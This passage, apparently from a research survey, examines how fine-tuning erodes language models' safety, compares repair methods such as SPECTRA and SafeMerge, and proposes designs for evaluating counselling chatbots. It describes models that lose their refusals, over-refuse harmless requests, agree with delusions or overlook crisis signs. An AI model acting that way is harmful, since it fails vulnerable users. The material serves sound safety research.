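| SafeMerge | 72.0 | 92.0 | 53.1 |

Fine-tuning barely changed medical accuracy but lowered refusals on HarmBench by 29.5 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the drop. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues found no measurable damage when they trained Llama 2 on ChatDoctor's medical questions and answers. The studies used different base models, training recipes and test prompts, so a good result with one model and medical dataset is weak evidence about another pair.

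In some cases, the fine-tuned model stopped refusing but did not give a harmful answer. When the researchers asked about removing controlled drugs without a record, it kept repeating a stock sentence about regulations, which wouldn't help anyone steal drugs.

SafeMerge and Task Arithmetic each recovered about half of the loss on HarmBench, in less than five seconds. SafeMerge did 5.5 points better on AdvBench, but this difference could be due to chance, because the refusal rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests only 200 prompts per benchmark. RESTA brought little or no benefit and lowered medical accuracy by about 4 points.

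The strength of the repair mattered more than the choice between the two better methods. In a separate run with Task Arithmetic at full strength, refusals dropped sharply to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, below the score of about 25% expected from guessing on these four-option questions. Presumably the change was large enough to break the model, so that it could no longer answer or refuse properly. A provider would have to find a suitable repair strength (α) for each customer's model, and use different prompts to choose α and to test the result.

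In a second case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate fell by only 4 points on a general safety test, but from 8.3% to zero on prompts about unfair lending. These percentages are consistent with only 24 prompts. If so, the model went from two refusals to none, while answers that justified a decision by a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 16 to 23, which is better evidence. The general test would have missed this change, and it might also miss harm specific to counselling.

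### Defences and repairs in the same tests

In the SafeTune experiments, Lisa, TAR, SPPFT and four other established defences barely did better than undefended fine-tuning. When the researchers tried them on other model families, their average refusal rate was no higher than 22%. These results are discouraging because the defences had done well in their developers' tests, though the researchers ran each one only once.

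SafeGrad, which adjusts each training step to avoid undoing the model's safety training, did much better. With it, Llama 3.1 8B refused 93.6% of harmful requests after legal training, compared with 51.9% without a defence. The paper sometimes labels this result "SafeGrad/Vaccine", so it is poor evidence about Vaccine. Task Arithmetic reached 72.8% on the same data. But SafeGrad raised refusals above the original model's 80.3%, so it may also make the model refuse harmless requests. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that their average doesn't separate appropriate refusals from indiscriminate ones.

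### A repair that acts on the refusal direction

SPECTRA, a method from November 2026, is designed to avoid this problem. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, start from earlier findings that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. They find this direction, r, by comparing the original chat model's average activity on harmful and harmless prompts. They then run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model to find the part of a layer's output that is most active on them. If Π is the projection onto that part, the repaired weight matrix is

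W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

For an input x, the layer used to produce h = Wx. It now produces

h′ = h + α (rᵀ Π h) r

so the repair adds a multiple of the refusal direction. The expression in brackets should be large when the input looks harmful to the model and close to zero when it looks harmless. The repair requires no further training and no safety data from the customer's field.

Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on five publicly available fine-tuned models. The table shows harmful scores before and after the repair.

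| Harmful score (%) | Plain AdvBench requests | GCG, an automated attack | Harmful requests in the model's own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama 2, legal | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

The last column is the most relevant to a provider of advice. The medical Llama model refused every plain AdvBench request but complied with more than a quarter of the harmful medical ones. SPECTRA reduced the in-field score for all five models, though by only two of 142 prompts for the finance version of Llama. It did not change either medical model's accuracy on medical questions.

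The main table has no scores for the original chat models, so it can't show whether fine-tuning had made the models less safe on plain requests, or how much of the lost safety SPECTRA restored. The researchers also tuned α and the size of the projected part separately for each model.

Chhabra and colleagues measured false refusals by giving each model 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. SPECTRA changed the false refusal rate by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, while SafeMerge raised it by 11.2 to 19.1 points. This is a reason to be cautious about SafeMerge's good result in the medical case study, which didn't report false refusals.

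SPECTRA's effect on longer conversations is less clear. On MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn ability, the Gemma finance model's score for following earlier instructions fell from 29.4% to 13.0% with SPECTRA, but the Gemma medical model's rose from 10.1% to 23.5%. Most scores were low even before SPECTRA was applied, so they are weak evidence of how it would affect a capable chatbot.

### From medical consultations to counselling

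A medical consultation is closer to counselling than a film review is, because a person describes a problem and gets advice. But the patient usually wants information, and a doctor's reply can be correct or incorrect. Someone seeking emotional support may need to talk for many turns without getting any advice, and a test like the medical exam questions can't measure how good the replies are.

Like the defences that weight training examples, SPECTRA may work less well with counselling data, because it depends on harmful and harmless messages producing different activity inside the model. If a message about self-harm produces activity like that of a harmful request, the repair could push the model towards refusing a person who needs a reply. Researchers could check for this by measuring rᵀΠh on real support messages and counting how often the repaired model refuses to reply.

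## What the safety and usefulness scores measure

A defence can pass a test on counselling data and still leave users at risk if the test misses the kinds of harm a counselling chatbot can do. Prompts like those in BeaverTails are single, openly harmful requests, but a counselling chatbot can do harm when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. For example, it might congratulate a user on decluttering when they mention giving away treasured possessions, a possible sign of suicide risk. It might also agree with a user who believes that the neighbours are sending messages through the television, or praise the willpower of someone who plans to stop eating.

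### Harms without a harmful request

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of failure. GPT-4o plays a patient in conversations of up to 20 turns, based on 200 written cases. Of these, 160 involve suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes in combination, and the other 40 involve no risk. The danger may emerge gradually, through hints of hopelessness, isolation or fear. A judge model then scores the chatbot on a 47-part rubric, which covers whether it recognised the risk and asked about it, and how well it behaved in general.

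Across 125 configurations of 33 models, the average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk, where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. A chatbot can therefore be supportive throughout and still not find out whether the user is in danger. Nobody seems to have measured how a fine-tuning defence affects the risk-exploration score, but a defence that makes a model wary of sensitive subjects might well lower it.

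The simulated patients may be a weakness. Vowels and colleagues compared them with real users only in conversations without risk, because the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk. It is therefore less certain that the simulated patients at risk are realistic.

### Keyword rules

The cheapest judge is a keyword rule like the one Cheung and Yang used, which counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". It costs almost nothing to run and always labels the same text the same way. It works reasonably well when models refuse in stock phrases, but it can easily misclassify emotional support.

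Suppose a user plans to stop taking their prescribed medication without telling their doctor. The rule gets both of these invented replies wrong.

| Reply | What the reply does | Verdict | Effect on the harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry it's been so hard. Stopping sounds like the right choice for you." | Supports a dangerous plan | Safe | Makes it too low |
| "That sounds exhausting. Could you call your doctor before you change anything?" | Gently redirects the user | Harmful | Makes it too high |

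More generally, let h be the true share of harmful answers, m the share of harmful answers that a judge misses, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The reported harmful score is then

S = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f

If m and f are the same with and without a defence, the reported benefit is the true benefit multiplied by 1 − m − f. The reported benefit is therefore too small, but it has the right sign unless the judge is worse than chance.

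The error is more serious when a defence changes how a model phrases its answers. Suppose that 20% of answers are harmful both with and without a defence. For the undefended model, m and f are both 10%, so the rule gives a harmful score of 26%. The defence trains the model to begin most answers with "I'm sorry", which raises m to 60% and lowers f to 5%. The score falls by 14 points, to 12%, although just as many answers are harmful. Many defences train models on stock refusals, so this could easily happen in practice.

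Some answers are hard to classify even for a person. In one of Cheung and Yang's examples, a user asks how to torture someone. The model trained with their remedy apologises, says it isn't sure what the user means, and offers to help once they explain. Cheung and Yang present this as a warm refusal, and a rule that searched for "sorry" would also count it as a refusal, but the offer to help makes that classification doubtful.

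### Trained classifiers and model judges

A trained classifier, such as the BeaverTails moderation model, is fine-tuned on answers that people labelled as harmful or harmless. It can recognise a harmful answer that contains an apology, but it may do badly on text unlike its training data. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers in the style of a story. This had almost no effect on people's judgements, but the share of harmful answers that three trained classifiers missed rose by 0.12, 0.20 and 0.24. If 20% of answers are harmful, a rise of 0.24 lowers the harmful score by 4.8 points. These classifiers might also miss more harm in counselling replies, which differ in style from the answers to blunt requests that they usually rate.

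A model judge is a general language model that scores answers by following written instructions. It can apply any criterion that researchers can describe, including whether a reply missed a sign of crisis, but tone can influence its verdict. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested this by adding an apology to the start of an answer and changing nothing else. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), such surface features, especially apologies, could shift a judge's safety preferences by up to 98%. These judges chose the safer of two answers, and a judge that scores one answer at a time may be less affected by them.

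The choice of judge can change a result considerably. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges, covering all three types, on 600 answers. All eight agreed on only 55.5% of the answers. Agreement between two judges ranged from 59.9%, for a keyword rule and a strict model judge, to 94.2%, for two general models.

Model judges are less reliable on the qualities that matter most in counselling. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* compared four of them with human experts across 70,000 ratings. The judges inflated their scores, and although they were reliable on how informative a reply was and how much guidance it gave, they were less precise on empathy and somewhat unreliable on safety and relevance. If the inflation were the same for defended and undefended models, it would largely cancel out when the two were compared, but an error that depends on tone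 would still distort the comparison if the defence changed the model's tone.

A detailed rubric probably helps. The judge in K-Bench matched the consensus of clinicians on 94.2% of 6,751 ratings, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. This comparison favours the judge, because a consensus smooths out disagreements between individuals. The judge matched the consensus less often on the harder questions, at 87.0% of ratings for exploring risk and 77.5% for the severity of suicide risk. Pairs of clinicians agreed on only 65.7% of the severity ratings.

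*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 610 conversations about mental health from a larger medical benchmark for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria. Three judge models from different companies ranked 20 chatbots almost identically. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was at least 0.92, which means any two judges put about 96% or more of the pairs of chatbots in the same order. This is good evidence that the choice of judge matters less when the criteria are specific, although judges that agree could still share a bias.

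### How closely safety tests agree

Even when the judge is reliable, a score measures only what the test covers. Hossain and colleagues used StrongREJECT as their main measure of harm in TamperBench, partly because StrongREJECT scores tended to rise with three other safety scores.

| Test | Correlation with StrongREJECT | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| SafetyGap | 0.66 | 0.44 |
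| Policy-Eval | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The last column gives roughly the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, two tests with a correlation of 0.71 would agree about three quarters of the time on which of two randomly chosen models had become more harmful. With a correlation of 0.54, they would agree about two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance.

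Correlations like these support conclusions about large changes, such as a StrongREJECT score that rises from near zero to 0.85, but not a ranking of two defences whose scores differ by a few hundredths. Tampering affected some models far more than others in TamperBench, so the correlations would probably be lower among defences with similar scores.

All four tests measure responses to harmful requests, so they don't show how StrongREJECT scores relate to how often a model misses signs of crisis or agrees with delusions. If two tests of the same general kind correlate at only 0.54, a test of harmful requests may predict these other failures very poorly.

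### Less consistent scores after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also make the same test less repeatable. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an Alpaca sample of the same size, with five random seeds for each combination. They measured the proportion of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench that each model fulfilled.

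Across five runs of the benchmark on the same model, with some randomness in its word choice, the results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Differences between training runs added to this variation. In the most extreme case, the Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four passes over Dolly. That 9-point gap is larger than the benefit Cheung and Yang measured for their remedy on two of four models fine-tuned on mental health data.

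A likely explanation is that fine-tuning leaves a model undecided about more requests. If the model fulfils request i with probability pᵢ, the standard deviation of the score over n requests is

√[Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / n

With 440 requests, the score's standard error is about 0.7 percentage points if every pᵢ is 0.02, and about 2.4 if every pᵢ is 0.5. A set of prompts large enough to score the original model precisely may therefore be too small for the fine-tuned one. In one example, Fraser and colleagues gave the same model the same hateful request twice. The first response scolded the user, and the second made racist remarks.

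They also found that a model can fulfil a request without producing harmful text. When a prompt asked for insults to use at a family dinner, SORRY-Bench's judge counted both models' answers as compliance. The Llama model's answer was a harmless remark about the economy, which Google's Perspective tool scored 0.04 out of 1 for toxicity. The Mistral model's answer was a string of abuse that scored 0.90. A harmfulness score based only on compliance would be the same for both.

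### Harm that appears after several turns

Most of the harmfulness scores in this literature come from a model's first reply, when it may be safest. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on conversations of 3 to 10 turns, using 4,053 conversations in English and Chinese. People wrote each conversation using one of seven strategies to lead the chatbot towards unsafe content. A judge model rated every reply from 1 to 10, and the lowest rating became the conversation's score. The judge agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time in a check of 100 conversations.

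Safety scores fluctuated over the first three turns and dropped clearly after the fourth. The decline was steepest for aggression and for ethics, a category that includes encouraging self-harm or abuse. Cao and colleagues show this pattern for only one of the seven strategies, in which the user argues from false premises. That strategy is at least somewhat relevant to counselling, where a user may sincerely hold a false belief and defend it.

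The writers pressed harder as each conversation went on, so these results don't show that length alone makes models less safe. The earlier replies in each conversation came from one of three other chatbots rather than the model under test, so the test can't show whether a model's own early mistakes, such as agreeing with a delusion, make later ones more likely.

Using the lowest rating makes sense for counselling, because a single dangerous reply may cause harm. But it gives longer conversations worse scores even when the risk per reply is constant. If every reply has an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, about 14% of three-turn conversations and 40% of ten-turn conversations contain at least one unsafe reply. A comparison of two defences therefore has to use conversations of the same length.

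### Usefulness when there is no single right answer

Fine-tuning accuracy is easy to define for film reviews and maths problems because each example has a correct answer. When a model is trained for counselling, researchers need another way to check whether a defence has stopped it from learning the task, because two good counsellors might respond quite differently to the same message.

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) asked 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 real questions from an online forum. Each question had four answers, one from each of three models and the most popular one from a therapist on the forum. Five professionals rated each answer on six criteria without knowing who had written it. Their ratings agreed well, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.72 and 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement) for the five criteria with numerical scales.

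| Average rating | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Online therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.28 | 4.29 | 3.26 | 2.60 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.37 | 4.22 | 2.76 | 2.72 |
| Specificity (1–5) | 3.46 | 4.63 | 3.50 | 3.29 |
| Factual consistency (1–4) | 3.53 | 3.70 | 3.52 | 2.92 |
| Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | 1.78 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 2.56 |
| Contains medical advice that needs a professional | 7% | 14% | 8% | 17% |

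Llama 3.3 had the best rating on every criterion except the last, where raters flagged its answers twice as often as GPT-4's. A single quality score would hide that difference. The therapists' answers were informal forum posts and all the models have since been superseded, so the table doesn't show that Llama 3.3 is a better counsellor than a therapist.

In a pilot, Li and colleagues tried two models that other researchers had fine-tuned for mental health or medicine. Both did so poorly on open-ended questions that Li and colleagues left them out of the main study. Fine-tuning on a subject can evidently make a model worse at talking to people about it. An evaluation of a defence should therefore compare the defended model with both the original model and an undefended fine-tuned one.

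CounselBench's use for this purpose is limited by how much of professionals' time it takes. The median professional took 82 minutes to rate 20 answers, so five ratings for each of 100 answers would take around 34 hours for every model tested. Model judges would be much cheaper, but when Li and colleagues tried nine of them, the judges overrated the models' answers and overlooked safety concerns that the professionals had raised.

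The other limit is that each conversation ends after one reply. The CounselBench prompt, which *CARE-MH* (2026) reproduces, tells the model to assume that there will be no further interaction. This discourages the questions about risk that K-Bench rewards. Giving complete, polished advice could therefore help a model do well on CounselBench but make it do badly in a longer conversation.

CounselingBench, published by Nguyen and others in 2025, has a similar name but is a different kind of test, which Li and colleagues describe as an exam-style test of knowledge with an answer key. It is easy to score without a judge, but *Psychological Counseling Ability of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model that knows counselling theory may not be able to practise it. Strong models may also find such exams too easy. In *PsychCounsel-Bench* (2025), which is based on the US National Counselor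 Examination, GPT-4o exceeded the standard for a licence, while small models were unreliable. Since most studies of defences use small models, an exam could still show whether a defence has damaged their knowledge.

Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *Graph2Counsel*, used both benchmarks after fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 760 synthetic counselling sessions. The model improved on several measures and matched the comparison models on others. They also tested it in longer conversations with 100 simulated clients, using a judge model and experts' criteria. They used two scales from psychotherapy research to choose how to generate the training sessions. The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale rates a therapist's skills from 0 to 6, and the Working Alliance Inventory rates the bond between client and therapist, and their agreement on goals and tasks, from 1 to 7. These measures could replace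 fine-tuning accuracy in a test of a defence. Such a test would still need separate safety measures, because a model could form a strong bond with a client by agreeing with everything they said.

### When a refusal fails the user

Fraser and colleagues point out that a model can get a perfect score on any test of harmful requests by refusing every request. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. *PsychoSafe* argues that in counselling, a blunt refusal of a harmful request may prevent direct harm but still fail the person who made it. A chatbot shouldn't help someone to end their life, but replying only "I can't help with that" offers them no support.

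*PsychoSafe* scores refusals on four criteria. A judge model decides whether the answer refuses and whether it refers the user to outside help, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It also rates psychological grounding and relevance from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. The overall score is the average of the four values. A bare refusal might get 1 for refusing, 0 for referral, the lowest rating for grounding and a middling 3 for relevance. Its overall score would be

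(1 + 0 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 37.5%

although a refusal test would count it as perfectly safe. (The judge's agreement with two human raters was moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 and 0.61.)

A refusal rate would not show most of the improvement that *PsychoSafe* achieved. With a generic system prompt, Qwen 3.5 27B refused 90.6% of 500 requests about subjects such as suicide, drugs and violence, but referred the user to outside help in only 64.8% of its answers. With a detailed prompt based on psychological first aid and similar methods, it refused 96.0% of the requests and referred the user to help in 95.2% of its answers. The overall score rose from 71.9% to 92.0%.

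After fine-tuning on supportive refusals, the same model refused every request and almost always gave a referral, but its relevance rating fell from 3.90 to 3.37. It often gave a generic crisis response, treated some factual questions as emergencies, and mistook some victims for people planning to hurt others. A defence that mixes a small set of stock refusals into counselling data could cause similar problems, and its harmful score would still look excellent.

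Two standard benchmarks gave very different results for this fine-tuned model. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 200 harmful ones with similar wording.

| Percentage, with no system prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests fulfilled | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Harmful XSTest requests refused | 59.0 | 17.0 |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 13.2 | 3.6 |

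The model scored as perfectly safe on SORRY-Bench but refused far fewer harmful requests on XSTest than before. It also refused fewer harmless prompts, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. The training helped mainly on requests like those in the training data. The benchmarks also used different judges, which could explain part of the disagreement if one of them didn't classify a supportive reply as a refusal.

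The detailed prompt had the opposite effect on XSTest. Without any fine-tuning, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 59.0% to 78.5% and of harmless ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. A counselling service receives many harmless messages that look dangerous, such as a user describing how they stopped harming themselves, so the same rise in over-refusal would probably affect a larger share of its users than of a general assistant's.

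## Designing an evaluation whose result carries over

A useful evaluation begins with the claim its result is meant to support. For example, a fine-tuning service might want to claim that the defence lowers the harmful score by at least 5 points, without making the chatbot's replies worse, when an honest customer trains one of the service's models on support conversations in which up to 5% of the replies are accidentally harmful. This claim determines most of the conditions in S(D; B, H, p, R, M, Q, J). The service chooses the models and limits the training recipe, so it can test the few combinations it offers. It can't choose the customer's data, so the evaluation has to vary B widely.

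A developer that releases weights would instead claim that nobody with a given training budget can make the model more harmful than a stated limit. Testing this claim requires searching over training recipes, as Hossain and colleagues automated in TamperBench, and the ordinary data matter less. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends that developers also try attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. It suggests setting the limit at the original model's harmfulness before any attack. Under a weaker standard, the defended model need only be less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, and the paper argues that this shouldn't count as a defence. A positive benefit E shows only that the defended model meets the weaker standard. An evaluation should therefore compare the defended model with both the original model and the undefended one.

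### Choosing ordinary data by their properties

Researchers can choose datasets for properties that might change the result. The earlier evidence suggests six.

| Property | Why it could change the result |
|---|---|
| Answer length | It determines how much of the training text is harmful at a given share p |
| Openness | GPT-3.5 lost far more safety when the same material had open-ended replies |
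| Number of turns | A conversation can be one training example or many, and harm may appear late |
| Emotional content | Some support datasets greatly weakened refusals, while others had mixed effects |
| Closeness to harmful topics | A defence could mistake a good reply about self-harm for a harmful example |
| Language | Refusal training and judges may work less well outside English |

A minimum set could then contain seven kinds of data.

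| Kind of data | Dataset | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | SST2 | One-word answers, and a link to earlier papers |
| Reasoning | GSM8K | Answers that a program can check, with room for improvement |
| Code | SQL generation | Structured output; code weakened some models' refusals far more than maths did |
| Open instructions | Dolly | Free text that can weaken refusals without any harmful examples |
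| Multi-turn chat | UltraChat | Conversations with an assistant, mostly without distress |
| Professional advice | ChatDoctor | Long replies to people with a problem; earlier results on medical data conflict |
| Emotional support | ESConv | Many turns between real people, one of whom is upset |

Comparing results across these datasets can help explain a failure. If a defence works on Dolly but fails on both UltraChat and ESConv, the number of turns is a likely reason. If it fails only on ESConv, the emotional content is more likely. The datasets differ in other ways too, so either explanation would need a follow-up experiment to confirm it.

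Researchers could remove differences in dataset size by taking 1,000 examples from each source, or by matching the sources by the number of answer tokens. They could also state how they divided conversations into examples. They should publish the six properties for each dataset so that customers can see which tested dataset is closest to their own.

### What four tasks can predict about a fifth

Suppose that a defence has harmful scores of 4%, 5%, 6% and 9% on four tasks. (These numbers are invented.) The mean is 6 and the standard deviation, s, is 2.16. A 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 2.6 to 9.4. But a customer with a fifth task needs a prediction interval, which is a range for the score on one new task:

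mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here k is the number of tasks, and t comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating s from so few scores. With four tasks, t is 3.18 and the interval is 6 ± 7.7. Scores can't be negative, so the range is 0 to about 13.7, which means the harm score on the new task could plausibly be more than twice the average.

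Testing more tasks narrows the interval, but only up to a point. With seven tasks that had the same mean and spread, it would run from 0.3 to 11.7. With an unlimited number, it would still run from 1.8 to 10.2, because the tasks themselves differ.

The same calculation can be applied to Booster, a real defence. In *Antibody*'s tests, Booster's benefit was 22.0 points on SST2, 18.7 on AG News, 14.9 on GSM8K and 2.6 on AlpacaEval. The mean is 14.5, but the prediction interval for a fifth task runs from about −16 to 45, so these four results can't rule out that Booster would make a model more harmful on a new task.

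In robotics, *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) reports both kinds of interval for several changes to robots' training data. For one comparison, the estimated effect was 6.4 points. The 90% interval for the average ran from −2.9 to 17.8, and the interval for a new task ran from −17.9 to 41.1.

Medical researchers use prediction intervals when they combine the results of several trials. A standard formula in that field uses k − 2 degrees of freedom, which would raise the upper limit in the invented example from 13.7 to 16.4. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that a 95% interval covers 95% of true effects only on average, over many repetitions. In their simulations with few studies, most intervals covered nearly all the effects, so others must have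 covered far fewer than 95%.

A provider may find a proportion easier to use. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the expected share of comparable studies with a relevant benefit or harm. In the invented example, about 10% of similar tasks would have a harmful score above 10%.

All these calculations assume that the new task resembles the tested ones. Counselling may be too different, in which case the interval doesn't apply and the defence has to be tested on counselling directly.

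### Generalizability theory

Results also vary between models and between seeds. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced in 1963, divides the variation in a set of scores among such sources, called facets. Researchers can then estimate how reliable a different design would be before running it.

They first decide what the scores should distinguish, which in this case is one defence from another. Suppose that they test each defence on n_B benign datasets and n_M models, with n_s seeds for each combination. The reliability of the resulting ranking is

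G = σ²_D / [σ²_D + σ²_DB/n_B + σ²_DM/n_M + σ²_DBM/(n_B n_M) + σ²_e/(n_B n_M n_s)]

where σ²_D is the variance between the defences' true average benefits. The next two terms measure how much the defences' relative benefits change between datasets (σ²_DB) and between models (σ²_DM). σ²_DBM covers changes specific to one combination of dataset and model, and σ²_e covers the variation between seeds. If G is close to 1, a repeat with new datasets, models and seeds should rank the defences in much the same way.

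For illustration, let the five variances be 50, 60, 20, 20 and 30, in the order of the formula. Each design in the table uses 36 runs per defence.

| Datasets | Models | Seeds | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |

With three datasets and two models, even an unlimited number of seeds would raise G only to 0.60. The researchers would do better to use the same computing time on more datasets and models, as long as they keep enough repeats to measure the variation between seeds.

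Other kinds of evaluation show the same pattern. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) ran a simulation of language models rating learners' English. Repeating one prompt on one model five times raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78. Four ratings spread over two prompts and two models gave a reliability of 0.88.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used results from tests of AI agents to project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. By contrast, adding unlimited tasks of the same kind to a benchmark would raise its reliability by at most about 0.10. Reliability also depended on what was being ranked. It was at least 0.94 on every benchmark for complete systems, each made up of a model and the software around it, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying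 models alone.

The evidence for safety scores is less encouraging. Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks in *Safety Under Scaffolding* and found that a single combined score had a reliability of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Gringras concludes that such a score isn't a sound basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. There is the same reason to doubt an average harmful score over seven kinds of training data until someone has measured its reliability.

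Two or three models are too few for the theory to estimate the variation between models well. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance in how severely three models rated was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A service that offers only two models can avoid part of this problem by making no claim about any others. High reliability also doesn't prove that a score measures harm. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the simulated ratings, and none of the reliability checks detected it.

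### Keeping counselling data out of the tuning

Most defences have settings that someone must choose, such as λ in Booster and SaRFT. If developers choose them using counselling data, a good result on that data may not carry over to a customer whose data differ.

A developer should therefore choose every setting using the other six sources and keep the whole emotional support domain for the final test. Someone who tuned a defence on MentalChat16K would already have fitted it to mental health conversations, even if they had never used ESConv.

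With more computing time, researchers could hold out each of the seven domains in turn. They would choose the settings on the other six, measure the benefit on the held-out domain, and compare it with the benefit from settings chosen on that domain. A large drop in most domains would suggest that customers with unusual data may also see less benefit. The harmful examples also need to include at least one kind of harm that was not used to prepare the defence.

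### Harmful data, models and recipes

The harmful data would come from three sources that cover different problems. BeaverTails supplies openly harmful answers and allows comparison with earlier results. DiaSafety supplies replies that are harmful only in context, such as one that overlooks a hint of self-harm. The third source could be bad advice, such as a reply that encourages someone to stop taking their medication. Professionals would need to check the bad-advice data.

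Testing defences on fine-tuning sets in which 1%, 5% and 20% of the examples are harmful would cover cases from a plausible accident to a deliberate upload. Researchers should also report the share of answer tokens that are harmful.

The two models should come from different families, because tuned Booster helped Qwen3-8B much more than Llama-3-8B. Both should refuse most harmful requests before any fine-tuning, or fine-tuning will have little safety to remove. A service could test its default fine-tuning settings and then the harshest settings customers can choose.

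### Counting the runs

With emotional support held out, six benign sources remain. Combining them with three harmful sources, three shares, two models and three seeds gives

6 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 324 runs per defence

A partial design can test each benign source with three of the nine combinations of harmful source and share. The table shows one way to rotate the combinations.

| Benign sources | 1% harmful | 5% harmful | 20% harmful |
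|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, UltraChat | Open harm | Harm in context | Bad advice |
| GSM8K, Dolly | Harm in context | Bad advice | Open harm |
| SQL generation, ChatDoctor | Bad advice | Open harm | Harm in context |

Every benign source is still paired with every share and every kind of harm, and every kind of harm is paired with every share. For the second model, the researchers would move each pair of benign sources down one row to cover different combinations. There would be 36 combinations in all. Running each once, then repeating one combination per benign source and model with two more seeds, would take 60 runs.

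| Runs per defence | Full design | Partial design |
|---|---|---|
| Six sources with harmful examples | 324 | 60 |
| Six sources, clean data | 36 | 36 |
| Six sources, clean data, harsher recipe | 36 | 12 |
| ESConv, with and without harmful examples | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 456 | 168 |

The design keeps all 60 runs on ESConv because they test the claim directly. It also keeps three seeds for clean data, which most honest customers upload. To save runs, it leaves out some other combinations, so a defence that fails only when, say, medical data contain 20% bad advice could pass if that combination isn't tested. Researchers also need to analyse all the benign sources jointly to separate the effect of the share of harmful data from that of the kind of harm, because the two are mixed within any one source.

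The undefended model needs the same runs, but one set can be used for every defence being compared. *Antibody* reports that an undefended run takes 16 minutes. At that rate, 336 runs would take about 90 hours on one data-centre GPU, which is far less than Cheung and Yang's study took. Long conversations, larger models and the defence's own computations would increase the 90 hours, perhaps several times over.

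Judging the replies could cost more than the training. At the pace of the professionals in CounselBench, fully rating one model would take about 34 hours. Professionals could rate three versions of each base model after clean ESConv training (the original, the undefended and the defended) in about 200 hours. A model judge, checked against these ratings, would have to assess the rest.

### Controls and reporting

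The clean-data and undefended runs serve as controls, because each answers a question that the others can't.

| | Clean data | With harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | Do the ordinary data weaken refusals by themselves? | How much more damage do the harmful examples do? |
| **With the defence** | Does the defence make an honest customer's model less safe or less useful? | How much of the damage does the defence prevent? |

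Without the clean-data column, nobody would have noticed that Lisa appeared to make models less safe when there were no harmful examples.

The existing benchmark CIFR is a partial model for this part of the design. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) introduced it to test defences for fine-tuning services against customers who hide harmful content in their data. CIFR pairs harmful fine-tuning runs with six benign ones: two for general questions and instructions, two for protein science and two that copy a stronger model's answers. It tests each benign model on its intended use and, separately, on harmful requests. It also reserves some kinds of attack for the final test, so developers can't tune a defence to them.

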